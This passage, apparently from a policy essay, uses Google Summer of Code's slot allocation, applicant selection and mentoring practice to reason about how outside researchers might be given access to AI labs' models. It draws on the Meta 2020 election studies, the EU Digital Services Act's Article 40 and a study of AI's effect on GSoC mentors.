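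The ranked list is also the organisation's request for slots. An organisation that ranks ten proposals is asking for ten slots, and if Google grants eight, the top eight automatically become projects. In 2025 organisations had three weeks to submit their lists, and Google then took about a week to decide how many slots each would get. Google's *GSoC 2025 Mentor and Org Admin Email Archive* (2025) warned that any organisation that missed the ranking deadline would get no contributors.

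Google lets each organisation choose how to rank proposals. The Apache Software Foundation's *Mentee Ranking Process*, which dates from an earlier version of the programme's software, describes an elaborate method. A mentor scores each proposal out of 19 on seven measures, including the applicant's skills (up to 4 points), the quality of the plan (up to 4) and the chance of success as judged from an interview (up to 3). Administrators then recheck proposals near the expected cut-off, because some mentors mark more generously than others. If proposals tie at the cut-off, administrators put them in order in case Google grants an extra slot. They may mark a tied proposal down if its mentor already has a higher-scoring one.

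Apache says it aims to find the best newcomers, not the best projects. A model-access scheme would have to give more weight to the study itself, and a lab scoring studies of its own model might favour some questions over others.

### When two organisations want the same person

Applicants can apply to several organisations, so two organisations sometimes choose the same person. Google estimates that this happens around 10 to 20 times a year. The applicant normally goes to the organisation that ranked their proposal higher, for example second rather than fifth, and the other organisation can fill its slot from further down its list. Google uses an AI system to break ties.

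Since 2025 applicants have also been able to rank their own proposals by preference, and only Google's administrators see the ranking. If the winning organisation was not the applicant's first choice, Google asks whether that organisation will release the applicant to the preferred one. The winning organisation can refuse, for example because it has no other good candidate for an important project.

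### How Google sets the numbers

The total number of slots depends on how many contributors Google is willing to fund each year. In 2008, Google allocated money for 1,000 projects and said it might fund up to 100 more if great proposals were missing out, according to a company message that Fulmer (2008) forwarded to the Squeak programming community in *Preliminary slot count*. Squeak's provisional share was four slots, although Fulmer thought the community could handle ten.

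Google publishes several limits on how it divides the slots. Every organisation that takes part gets at least one, a first-year organisation rarely gets more than two, and no organisation gets more slots than the number of proposals it ranked. The number of mentors also limits the allocation, so an organisation that asks for ten slots with five registered mentors will get five or fewer.

An organisation that finds no excellent proposals can tell Google that it will take nobody that year. Google then removes it from the season, which does not count against it in later ones. Google's *Introducing the 185 Organizations for GSoC 2026* (2026) listed one more organisation in February than Google counted in April, so at least one had apparently dropped out. Google did not explain why.

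Within these limits, Google uses its judgement. Stephanie (2024), the programme's lead, listed as factors an organisation's mentoring experience, feedback from its past contributors, its record of meeting deadlines, its open-source work and the number of mentors available. Umbrella organisations, which take part on behalf of many smaller projects, often get more slots. The mix of project sizes also matters. According to Google's *Selecting a Student*, an organisation that ranks seven large projects above three medium ones should expect fewer slots than if it had mixed the sizes in its ranking.

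Google calls the allocation an "internal process" and publishes no full formula. An organisation can therefore improve its chances but cannot calculate how many slots it should get or show that Google made a mistake.

Scheel (2009), in *How does google allocate the slots for organizations?*, forwarded a more detailed explanation from Google. Google first divided the slots by popularity, so an organisation that received 20% of all applications would get about 20% of the slots, up to the number it had requested. Google shared any surplus among the other organisations, again by popularity, and then adjusted the results by hand. Organisations gained slots if their students had passed or become long-term developers, and could lose them if students had disappeared or the organisation had needed too much help. Google's current guidance does not list popularity among the inputs.

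### The pressure on places

Acceptance rates in 2026 varied widely between organisations. The Rust Project received 96 proposals and had 13 accepted, about one in seven. ArduPilot, which develops autopilot software for drones and other vehicles, had three slots for 130 proposals, or one in 43, according to its *Note on GSoC 2026 Results* (2026). Django, a widely used framework for building websites, had over 200 proposals for four projects, according to the Django Software Foundation's *Announcing the Google Summer of Code 2026 contributors for Django* (2026), so fewer than one in 50 succeeded. The small group of volunteers who run Django's part of GSoC could not give applicants individual feedback.

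Django received more than twice as many proposals as Rust but less than a third as many slots, which suggests that an organization's popularity no longer has much effect on how many slots it gets. This isn't proof, because Django may have ranked only four proposals.

Rust rejected some proposals for reasons other than Google's quota. Under the rule of one project per idea, it had to reject at least 13 of the 14 proposals for the most popular topic. It also had to cancel some projects because several mentors had recently lost the funding for their Rust work. It chose between other proposals to avoid giving one mentor too many projects, although three mentors still ended up with two each.

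In 2025, organisations' own choices eliminated far more proposals than Google's quota did. Organisations received 23,559 proposals and asked Google for just over 1,675 slots, so they turned down about 93% of the proposals themselves. Google (2025) later put the number of contributors at 1,280, slightly more than it had first announced, which means its quota eliminated nearly a quarter of the projects that organisations wanted. If Google had funded every request, the acceptance rate per proposal would have risen only from about 5.4% to 7.1%.

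For some organisations, however, the quota is the main obstacle. The Julia Language, a programming-language community, tells Google the minimum and maximum number of slots it wants, and has historically received fewer than the minimum. It sometimes pays for extra projects itself, on the same timetable and with the same expectations. The quota limits only what Google funds, so an organisation with enough money and mentors can run more projects.

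### Ten places at three labs

Suppose an outside administrator has ten research places to divide among three labs. Labs A and B have hosted researchers before, and Lab C is new. Each lab that takes part gets at least one place, no lab gets more than it has ranked, and a new lab gets at most two. Every ranked proposal has its own supervisor. The administrator starts with Google's older rule, because the current one is not public:

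initial share = 10 × (proposals to the lab ÷ proposals to all labs)

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Lab | Proposals received | Proposals ranked | Initial share | After the limits | Final places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| C (new) | 25 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Lab A's popularity would earn it seven places, but it has supervisors for only six projects. Lab B would earn half a place but receives the minimum of one, and the newcomer cap reduces Lab C's share to two. The one remaining place goes to Lab B because the other labs have reached their limits. Lab A's six highest-ranked projects go ahead, along with the top two at each of the other labs.

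If the researcher Lab A ranks fourth is also Lab C's first choice, the researcher goes to Lab C, as in GSoC. Lab A could then offer the freed supervisor another proposal. If the supervisor doesn't want any other, the place can go to Lab B's third choice. But the researcher may have wanted to study Lab A's model in particular, and studying Lab C's model would not answer the same question. A model-access scheme should therefore probably give more weight to applicants' preferences than GSoC does.

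Dividing places by popularity makes an applicant's chances depend heavily on which lab they choose. Two of Lab B's five applicants succeed, compared with six of Lab A's 70. The rule also rewards labs for the number of proposals they receive, which means little now that applicants can produce them with AI in minutes. An administrator could count only proposals that pass a basic check, or set the initial shares by the importance of each lab's models.

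### What a cap achieves

A cap makes each host set priorities. Lab B submits its list without knowing whether it will get one, two or three places, so it has good reason to put the study it values most at the top. But the final order may reflect tactics as well as merit. A GSoC organisation confident of getting five slots loses little by moving its fifth choice to first if another organisation also wants that applicant. It can also mix project sizes in its ranking to win more slots.

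GSoC's cap also limits places to the number of projects that mentors can supervise. Lab A cannot use a seventh place because nobody there is free to supervise another project. Without this limit, a lab could announce many places and leave the researchers unsupervised. In 2008, Google advised organisations not to ask for ten slots if they had ten great proposals but only two mentors.

The lower cap for newcomers lets a host learn on a small scale. Google says new organisations regularly find mentoring more work than they expected. Lab C has four willing supervisors but starts with two projects, which would let it test whether its computer systems and approval procedures work for outsiders. A small first group would also limit the damage if a researcher turned out to be hostile.

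### Who could do Google's job

All of this assumes that someone outside the labs sets the number of places. In GSoC, Google sets it, and can also settle disputes about eligibility or require an organisation to replace a mentor. Most participating projects belong to others, but Google leads a few open-source organisations, and its rules exclude them from the payments that other organisations receive for each contributor.

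A lab that ran its own access scheme would be funder, host and object of study, so rejected researchers could not tell whether the lab was short of supervisors or disliked their research question. Google could not be a neutral administrator because it develops frontier models and would be one of the hosts.

Even a neutral administrator would need more power than Google has in GSoC. Suppose Lab A decides to offer one supervisor instead of six, and so gets one place. Lab B can take three and Lab C two, so four of the ten places go unused, although 70 of the 100 proposals were for work at Lab A. GSoC's rules would not prevent this, because Google can limit how many contributors an organisation takes but cannot make it take more than it wants.

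Google rarely needs that power because organisations usually want more slots. Each slot brings an organisation a paid contributor, $500 and perhaps a long-term member, so the threat of losing future slots gives organisations a reason to complete their evaluations. A lab may expect an outside study of its model to take up staff time and possibly embarrass it, so it might be relieved to lose slots. The administrator would need a way to set a minimum number of slots, or to make taking part worth more to the lab than staying out.

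A government AI institute is most likely to get such powers, but it would not have them automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic have shared versions of their safety filters with British and American institutes. An institute that depends on such cooperation can request ten places but cannot insist on them. A government's power to stop access, which the United States used against two Anthropic models in June 2026, also does not give an institute the power to open a model to researchers.

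Legislation could provide that power. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can approve researchers and require a very large online platform to give them data for research on systemic risks. The platform can ask for changes if access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. A similar law for AI models could let an institute set a minimum number of places while labs kept the right to object on security grounds. Labs would probably object more often than platforms do, because model internals are more sensitive than most platform data. An institute that also tested models itself would have a further conflict, because its staff would compete with outside researchers for the same lab employees' time.

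A research funder would most closely resemble Google. It could publish a call, have independent experts review the proposals, and pay the researchers without giving the labs any say over the money. The cost would be manageable. Computing for ten places would cost about $600,000 at the rate Anthropic budgets for its fellows, which is about $60,000 each over four months. But a funder has authority only over the people and projects it pays for. A large lab could decline to take part with little financial loss, and the funder could do little about it beyond publishing the refusal. A funder would also not be neutral if its donors had invested in one of the labs.

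An industry body could get its authority from a contract among its members. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is one such body, though it does not run a scheme of this kind. Members could agree to offer a minimum number of places, use the same application form and accept a common vetting process. They would know what their own systems could safely support, which an outside funder might not. But the labs under study would pay for the administrator and could rewrite its rules. A lab that disliked the terms could also leave, so an industry body would be better suited to handling paperwork than to deciding how much scrutiny its members should face.

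None of the three could fill Google's role alone under present arrangements, but they could divide the work. A funder could pay the researchers and arrange independent review of their proposals, while an industry body handled the forms and common technical standards. A public authority would still have to set the minimum number of places and rule on labs' objections, which would require a legal mandate or a binding agreement with the labs.

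## Who gets chosen and which questions get studied

Even if a public authority guaranteed a number of places, a lab could still choose people it already likes and questions that don't trouble it. Either would cause selection bias, meaning that the people or questions included would differ systematically from those left out. GSoC has two decades of experience choosing people, but its record is less useful for choosing questions, because an open-source project loses little by accepting an awkward proposal.

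### Who applies and who gets in

Most people who register for GSoC never send a proposal for mentors to judge. According to Google, 98,698 people from 172 countries registered in 2025, and about 15% of that number sent a proposal. The applicants came from 130 countries and the accepted contributors from 68.

Of the applicants, 96.55% were applying for the first time. Among the contributors, 92.32% were in their first GSoC and 43.04% had not contributed to open source before that year's programme. Google published no matching profile of the rejected applicants, but the two figures for first-timers give a rough estimate of success rates. About 526 of the 15,240 applicants had applied before, including the roughly 98 of the 1,280 contributors who had taken part before. At least about 19% of repeat applicants were therefore accepted, compared with at most about 8% of first-time applicants. Former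 participants may write better proposals, or mentors may prefer people they know.

The effect of experience in open source is harder to work out. About 57% of contributors had some, but the share among rejected applicants is unknown. If it was also 57%, applicants with and without experience had the same 8.4% chance of acceptance. If it was 20%, experienced applicants succeeded about 21% of the time and the others about 5%. Women made up 10% of GSoC students in 2014, but without their share among applicants, nobody can tell whether organisations turned women away or few applied.

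### Unpaid work before the decision

In *Google Summer of Code*, Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2019) asked 141 students from the 2010 to 2015 seasons whether they would still have joined GSoC without each of its attractions. About 67% said they would not have joined without a technical challenge, 44% without something to add to their CV, and 30% without the stipend. Of the 53 mentors who answered a parallel survey, 91% thought the stipend was essential to students. Although the mentors were describing students in general rather than these 141, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many mentors misjudge why people apply.

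Mentors who suspect that applicants mainly want the money have a reason to look for proof of commitment, such as unpaid work. Google tells organisations never to accept anyone on a proposal alone. GNU Octave, a numerical computing software project, went further and accepted only applicants who had already contributed. In the survey, 49 of the 141 students had contributed to their chosen project before GSoC, 19 of them only rarely.

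Code records show a similar pattern. Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2017), in *Students' Engagement in Open Source Projects*, traced the contributions of 367 students from the 2013 to 2015 seasons. Of the 307 who were new to their project, about 23% began contributing before they knew whether they had been accepted. Both samples include only accepted students, so they can't show how many people did the same work and were rejected.

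Early work, such as fixing a small bug, shows that an applicant can find their way around the code and respond to criticism, which a polished proposal no longer shows now that AI can write one. But if every applicant in 2026 had spent 40 hours on early work, together they would have spent about 534 hours for each place, more than the 350 hours of a large project. People who need to earn money during those weeks are the least able to compete, and ten of the surveyed students said they had used the stipend for living expenses.

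*A Theory of the Engagement in Open Source Projects* (Silva, Wiese and colleagues, 2020) analyses 25 organisations' applications to join GSoC. Some of these organisations accepted only students who had already contributed code and had a good relationship with a potential mentor. The paper warns that such rules can harm under-represented groups.

### People the lab already knows

Outsiders cannot prove their ability by fixing bugs in a closed model, so lab staff would have to judge applicants by other signs, such as a past internship, a joint paper or a recommendation from a colleague. Most of these depend on already having met the right people, whereas GSoC applicants can earn a mentor's good opinion in a public chat. A lab would also have a legitimate reason to favor people its staff know, since staff may consider a former colleague less likely to leak something.

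Researchers' ties to companies can become concentrated in a few people, as they have in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, looking for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such a tie, but 49% of the articles had at least one author who did. The best-connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Almost all authors with six or more of these articles had a tie.

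Companies may have sought out researchers who were already successful, or access to company data may have made those researchers successful. Either way, a newcomer would find it hard to catch up. GSoC accepts only students and beginners. A lab scheme could not do the same, but it could reserve some places for researchers who have never worked with the lab.

It could also pay shortlisted applicants to do a short, standard task on an open model. This would replace the unpaid early work and the personal recommendation. If 30 people each spent 20 hours on the task at $50 an hour, the total cost would be $30,000, or 5% of the $600,000 estimated earlier for ten researchers' computing.

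### Nationality

Security rules can exclude people whom both the lab and an independent panel would choose. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the US directive of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). An 18-day interruption would take up about a fifth of a 12-week project. A similar order could also leave an American researcher without a supervisor if the supervisor were a foreign national.

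A lasting rule of this kind would exclude most of a GSoC-style pool. Only 21 of the 141 students in the 2019 survey lived in the United States when they first took part. Residence differs from nationality, but probably not enough to change the picture much. Losing these people would also affect which questions get studied. A researcher from Sri Lanka may notice that a model gives worse safety advice in Sinhala than in English, which an all-American group might never think to check.

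RUSI objects mainly to secrecy. The executive order that created early government previews of advanced models set a classified threshold for which models it covers. If research access depended on a similar threshold, applicants could spend weeks on a proposal for a model they would never be allowed to study. An administrator should therefore publish any nationality conditions with the call for proposals and name the models they apply to.

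### Questions a lab would rather leave alone

If a GSoC contributor finds a serious flaw in an organisation's software, the organisation can fix it and improve its product. A lab also benefits from learning about flaws in its model, but a published flaw may delay a release, help a competitor or give a regulator grounds to intervene. The lab would therefore have reason to prefer studies that it expects to produce favourable results.

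Suppose outside researchers send a lab 100 proposals, and 50 of the proposed studies would find fault with its model. The lab approves 30% of those 50 and 90% of the other 50, and the researchers complete every approved study. These numbers are invented.

| | Would find fault | Would not find fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Completed studies | 15 | 45 | 60 |
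| Share of completed studies | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Three quarters of the completed studies are favourable, although only half of the proposed studies would have been. This can happen even if all 60 completed studies are honest and correct. Running more studies wouldn't help, since 6,000 chosen in the same way would also be 75% favourable.

The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two approval rates:

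odds of a favourable study after selection = odds before selection × (approval rate of favourable studies ÷ approval rate of fault-finding studies)

If a lab received equal numbers of favourable and other studies, and approved 90% of the favourable ones and 30% of the others, favourable studies would outnumber the others 3 to 1 among those approved. Approval rates of 9% and 3% would produce the same distortion with far fewer projects.

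A real lab would have to guess the results from the topic. If it guessed correctly 70% of the time, and approved 30% of the studies it expected to find fault and 90% of the rest, it would approve 24 fault-finding studies and 36 favourable ones, so 60% of the approved studies would be favourable. The bias shrinks when the lab predicts badly, but it doesn't disappear.

Nobody at the lab needs to intend this. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues call the mechanism "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). A company supports researchers whose existing views and methods suit it, then lets them work freely. The researchers remain honest, but they publish more and advance further than colleagues without support.

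Consistent with this, the 2026 study of social media research found that industry ties were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing, which often tested how individual users respond to false headlines. Such ties were scarce in research on platform dynamics. The study cannot show that company support caused the difference, since researchers who prefer experiments on users may have more reason to work with companies.

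### The Meta election studies

In 2020, Meta and a group of outside academics began to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. In some experiments, participants stopped using the platforms for a while or saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. The group planned 17 papers, and the first four appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023.

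Michael Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he found the studies rigorous and trustworthy but didn't consider the project a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission".

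The academics made the final decisions about methods and interpretation, and they accepted no payment from Meta. But Meta paid for the studies and kept the raw data, and it could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also declined to let the academics design and test new changes to the platforms. They could therefore study whether existing features caused polarisation, but not whether a different design would reduce it.

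One team wanted data on which users followed which, but Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team was using. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what else was possible. An outsider at an AI lab would face the same difficulty, because it's hard to request a model snapshot or an internal test without knowing it exists.

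Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to show large effects. The order had an innocent explanation, since experiments were quicker to analyse than studies that combined several sources of data. But it meant that the first headlines were about small or null effects.

The choice of academics was narrow too. Meta worked with American scholars connected to Social Science One, an earlier project for sharing Facebook data, and Wagner said one could argue that Meta had already vetted them. Some members had received earlier research grants from related companies, according to disclosures published by the NBER, an American economics research organisation. The academics refused Meta's money, which removed one conflict of interest, but they then needed their universities' resources to pay for research assistants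 and a publicity firm. Many researchers elsewhere could not have joined on those terms.

The researchers said they had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Two of them, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected a claim that they had let Meta control how they coded their variables, but agreed that companies should not have so much power over access to data.

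Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that academics in such projects had relied on the platforms' own classifiers and categories, which outsiders cannot check. They added that Meta had changed its algorithm to reduce polarisation during data collection, as part of its emergency "break glass" measures, and that the original papers did not explicitly mention this. If the usual feed was temporarily less polarising, an experiment comparing it with a chronological feed could underestimate the usual feed's effect.

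The charge that Meta wrote the findings is weak, because the outside researchers had final say over the conclusions. Wagner's objection still stands, because it concerns the data, the experiments Meta ruled out and the order of the papers. An AI lab could shape results in the same three ways even if it promised never to edit a conclusion.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticise the statistical standards. In one of the election studies, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect) of 0.015. After the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076 and they treated the result as not significant. In its research on Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta had accepted anything below 0.1. The correction was sound, so the fault lies in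 applying a looser standard to benefits than to harms. A scheme could prevent this by requiring each researcher to state the threshold in the proposal, and by applying the same rules to benefits and harms.

### Outside panels

An administrator could have independent experts choose the proposals instead of the lab. If the experts approved 60 of the 100 proposals in the illustration on scientific merit alone, about 30 of the approved studies would find fault and 30 would not.

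Finding independent experts would be difficult. In the journals covered by the 2026 study, 34% of the academics who edited social media papers had ties to the companies, a higher share than among authors. About 30% of the named reviewers did too, and no published article disclosed these ties. Some editors with industry ties also handled papers by their own recent co-authors. AI safety is a smaller field than social media research, and many of its specialists have worked for a lab or hope to, so a panel would need public declarations of interest and strict rules on when members must step aside. It could include statisticians and security specialists from other fields, who have less to lose by displeasing a lab, though they know less about language models.

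A veto on security grounds could bring much of the bias back. If the lab blocked half of the 30 fault-finding studies and a tenth of the 30 others, 15 and 27 would remain, and 64% of the completed studies would be favourable. This could happen even if every objection were sincere, because a study that looks for hidden deception is likely to need activations, which would raise more security objections than the ordinary replies used to study the model's politeness. The panel should be able to offer the researcher a safer form of access before it accepts a refusal.

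### Lotteries

Some research funders have experts remove weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for its Explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of applicants that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% of respondents considered a lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40% did for other types. The British Academy began a trial with its small research grants in 2022 and later reported a more diverse set of applicants. Comparing applicants across years can't show how much of the change the lottery caused or whether the resulting research was any better. Neither funder was choosing studies of its own products, so their experience is evidence about fairness between applicants more than about whether a lottery helps questions that are awkward for the funder.

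For model access, the main benefit of a lottery would be that reputation and friendship wouldn't affect the draw. But if the lab screens proposals first, the results will still reflect the lab's preferences. Ten studies drawn from the 60 in the table would include an average of 2.5 that find fault, compared with five if they were drawn from all 100 proposals.

A draw of ten studies from the balanced pool of 100 would still include three or fewer fault-finding studies about one time in six. The administrator could reduce this variation by drawing separately within broad topics, with, for example, four places for deception, three for safeguards and three for anything else.

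Unlike GSoC's ranking, a lottery could assign a researcher to a supervisor who doesn't want the project and might give it little time. But if supervisors had to volunteer first, the lab could influence the pool by discouraging them. As a compromise, supervisors could volunteer for a topic before seeing individual proposals.

### Published refusals

In the illustration, if the lab published only its 60 completed studies, readers would conclude that a quarter of studies find fault. If it also published the number of refusals, they could work out how wrong that figure might be. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 refused studies might have found fault, so the true share among the 100 proposals lies between 15% and 55%. The actual figure, 50%, is near the top of that range. Publishing the titles of the refused proposals and the reasons for refusal would narrow the range, because readers could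 see whether the lab had refused most of the proposals on deception.

Researchers can publish refusals themselves. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is a team's account of requesting TikTok data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The Irish regulator rejected the request because it failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or shown enough evidence of its independence and security. Such accounts help future applicants, but researchers who hope to work with a lab later may prefer not to publish them.

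The administrator should therefore routinely publish refusals. A title, a topic and a reason would usually be enough. Applicants could ask for a delay so that competitors don't take their ideas, and the administrator could leave out details that would help an attacker.

### A regulator's decision under Article 40

The regulator in the country where a platform is established decides on requests under Article 40, as the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains. For most large platforms that is Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the regulator in their own country. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers based in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator because the Irish regulator expects so many applications.

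The conditions address several of the problems in the Meta project. Researchers must disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM. They must also be free of commercial interests. They may live outside the EU, so the system is more open to foreigners than the American order of June 2026 was.

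The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to *Data access for vetted researchers* by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. The results so far are poor. The team that wanted TikTok's data applied on 28 October, the day the portal opened, and was rejected on 19 February 2026. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot of the process, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the rejection.

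By May, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). That month, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). In mid-September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened, the regulators had still not approved a request for non-public data, according to a record of a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). GSoC had gone from open applications to finished standard projects in about half that time.

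GSoC can move faster partly because its code is public, whereas Article 40 concerns private data, but paperwork also contributes to the delay. Applicants need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment, and security that meets international standards, and they must apply separately for each platform. Only researchers at academic institutions qualify. A large university with lawyers and a data protection office can meet these requirements more easily than a small one, so the process prevents the company's preferences from influencing selection but favours well-resourced institutions.

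A regulator's approval also depends on the company's cooperation. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). That puts the deadline in January 2027, more than a year after the portal opened.

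Article 40 now covers ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers studying systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections or on children, can therefore request OpenAI's non-public data on ChatGPT. This might include records of how the service handles certain topics. No approved request has tested whether the law also applies to activations or gradients, and OpenAI would have strong reasons to argue that it doesn't.

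A law written for model access could avoid some of the delay. If researchers worked only on the lab's own systems, they would not each have to prove that their university could store the data safely. The regulator could approve an institution once for several years, then judge only each researcher and proposal. The regulator would also need a deadline for its decisions, because the lab may retire the model during an eleven-month wait.

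## How much supervision mentors can give

Outside researchers need someone to supervise their work, even after a regulator has approved them and a lab has given them access to its systems. In GSoC, the supervisor is usually a volunteer with a few hours a week to spare.

### What a mentor does in a week

Google's *Roles and Responsibilities* tells mentors to set realistic goals, track progress, give feedback and help the contributor get code accepted. Much of what mentors teach newcomers has little to do with programming, such as how to ask useful questions, argue a technical point and credit other people's work. Mentors should be in touch with each contributor at least twice a week, and under Google's 2025 rules they must make their best efforts to answer requests within 36 hours.

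The rules also require each organisation to have alternates who can take over from a mentor. Google's *working with your mentor* advises contributors who have heard nothing for five days to contact the organisation's administrator or a backup mentor. OpenMRS, a medical-records project, asks mentors in its *GSoC* guidelines to copy the backup on their messages, so the backup can step in if an emergency keeps the mentor away for more than a week. The Plan 9 Foundation, which looks after an experimental operating system, assigns a backup to every project.

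Google's *Dear First Year Organization*, a letter of advice from organisations that have been through their first season, suggests that mentors spend two to four hours a week on each contributor, with more at the start. OpenMRS asks for at least four, and the *Google Summer of Code Administrative* page of OSGeo, a group of mapping projects, gives a range of two to ten. Over a 12-week project, two to four hours a week comes to 24 to 48 hours. Google pays the organisation $500 for each contributor, which works out at roughly $10 to $21 for each of those hours, and the mentor may receive none of it.

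Mentors therefore need other reasons to take part. *Understanding Mentors' Engagement in OSS Communities via Google Summer of Code* (Tan, Zhou and Zhang, 2023) used online data, a survey and interviews, and found that most mentors take part because they value the work itself. They mainly gained satisfaction, new skills and the respect of their peers. These mentors may stop if the work becomes less satisfying, even if it takes no more time.

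### From teaching to checking

Xing and colleagues studied how AI has changed the work by screening every thread on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to March 2026. They found 15 relevant threads with 194 replies, involving mentors from 25 organisations. All the threads dated from March 2025 or later, so the discussion began in the season when the number of applicants more than doubled.

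Fifteen mentors and administrators were interviewed in June and July 2026. They were chosen from 132 questionnaire respondents to vary in role, experience, size of organisation and opinion of AI. Five felt positive about AI tools in open-source development, four felt negative and six were neutral.

The interviewees said that proposals, first contributions and even conversations were poorer evidence of ability than they used to be. One mentor received proposals that still contained the phrase "here is the proposal you asked for". Another picked an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. A third asked contributors why they had made a change and got AI-generated replies.

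Mentors made up for the lost evidence by checking applicants more. Some watched applicants write code over a shared screen, and others relied on months of earlier contributions. One organisation had long used starter tasks of varying difficulty to tell applicants apart. AI made the tasks less useful for this, so the organisation's members had to meet more applicants, which took longer.

Mentors kept checking after selection because they could no longer assume that contributors had read the code they submitted. One mentor described submissions of 5,000 lines from people who expected a full review within two days. Contributors also learned less from reviews, because they could paste a mentor's explanation of what was wrong with a function into an AI tool and return better code without working out the correction themselves.

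AI also saved some mentors time. One, who used it for transcripts and summaries, doubted they could have managed the workload three or four years earlier. Automated first reviews gave contributors immediate feedback, although another mentor found that these reviews caught syntax errors but missed mistakes that take knowledge of the project to spot. Even a mentor who strongly disliked AI tools used one to look for security problems in larger changes.

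One small organisation left GSoC because the extra work was too much. Another skipped a season because it had too few mentors, though its administrator did not blame AI for the shortage. Both had fewer than ten regular contributors, so losing one or two people willing to mentor could have been enough to stop them taking part. The study can't show how many other organisations are close to withdrawing.

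The study has other limits. People with strong views may post more often to a mailing list. The researchers did not interview contributors, so the findings about learning are based on what mentors noticed. The last three interviews produced no new kinds of problem, which suggests that the list of problems is fairly complete, but 15 people are too few to show how common each one is. Two of the researchers run GSoC, which gave the team access to the private mailing list but may also have made some mentors more careful about what they said.

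The study did not measure mentors' hours either. Its only estimate of extra time is a guess from one mentor, who ran additional tests whenever a contributor disclosed using AI and said reviews took "maybe 20, 30% more" time.

### Banning AI or asking for an explanation

Google leaves the rules on AI to each organisation. In *GSoC 2026 Organization Applications now open*, Taylor (2026) wrote that some organisations strongly encouraged AI tools while others forbade any AI-generated code, and asked each organisation to make its expectations clear.

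A ban on AI use is hard to enforce. An interviewee whose project had a strict ban thought it "next to impossible" to be confident that AI had written something, and barred people only after finding definitive proof. Emoji in the code, outdated components and very large submissions can justify a closer look, but they don't prove that AI was used. Another interviewee saw mentors asking every other week whether to fail a contributor who had broken the organisation's AI rules.

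The alternative is to allow AI and require contributors to understand what they submit. Eclipse SW360, a project that helps companies keep track of software components, tells contributors not to submit generated code they can't understand, and holds them responsible for their submissions regardless of who or what wrote them. A mentor can check a contributor's understanding by asking why they chose one approach over another and how they tested the code. Xing and colleagues favour such rules because contributors also learn from these conversations.

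Their argument is convincing as long as the conversation happens live. In writing, a contributor can put the question to the same tool that produced the code. The mentor who got an AI-generated reply had asked this kind of question.

The study ends with a decision framework called AIM, for acceptable use, integration and mentoring capacity. An organisation first chooses one of five positions on AI:

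- A prohibitionist bans it for specified outputs.
- A skeptic restricts it by default and permits a short list of low-risk uses.
- An accommodator allows it for supporting tasks such as documentation.
- A pragmatist allows it throughout development, if contributors understand and check the results.
- An advocate treats it as a routine part of the work.

None of the interviewees' organisations had gone as far as the last position, which Xing and colleagues included to complete the range.

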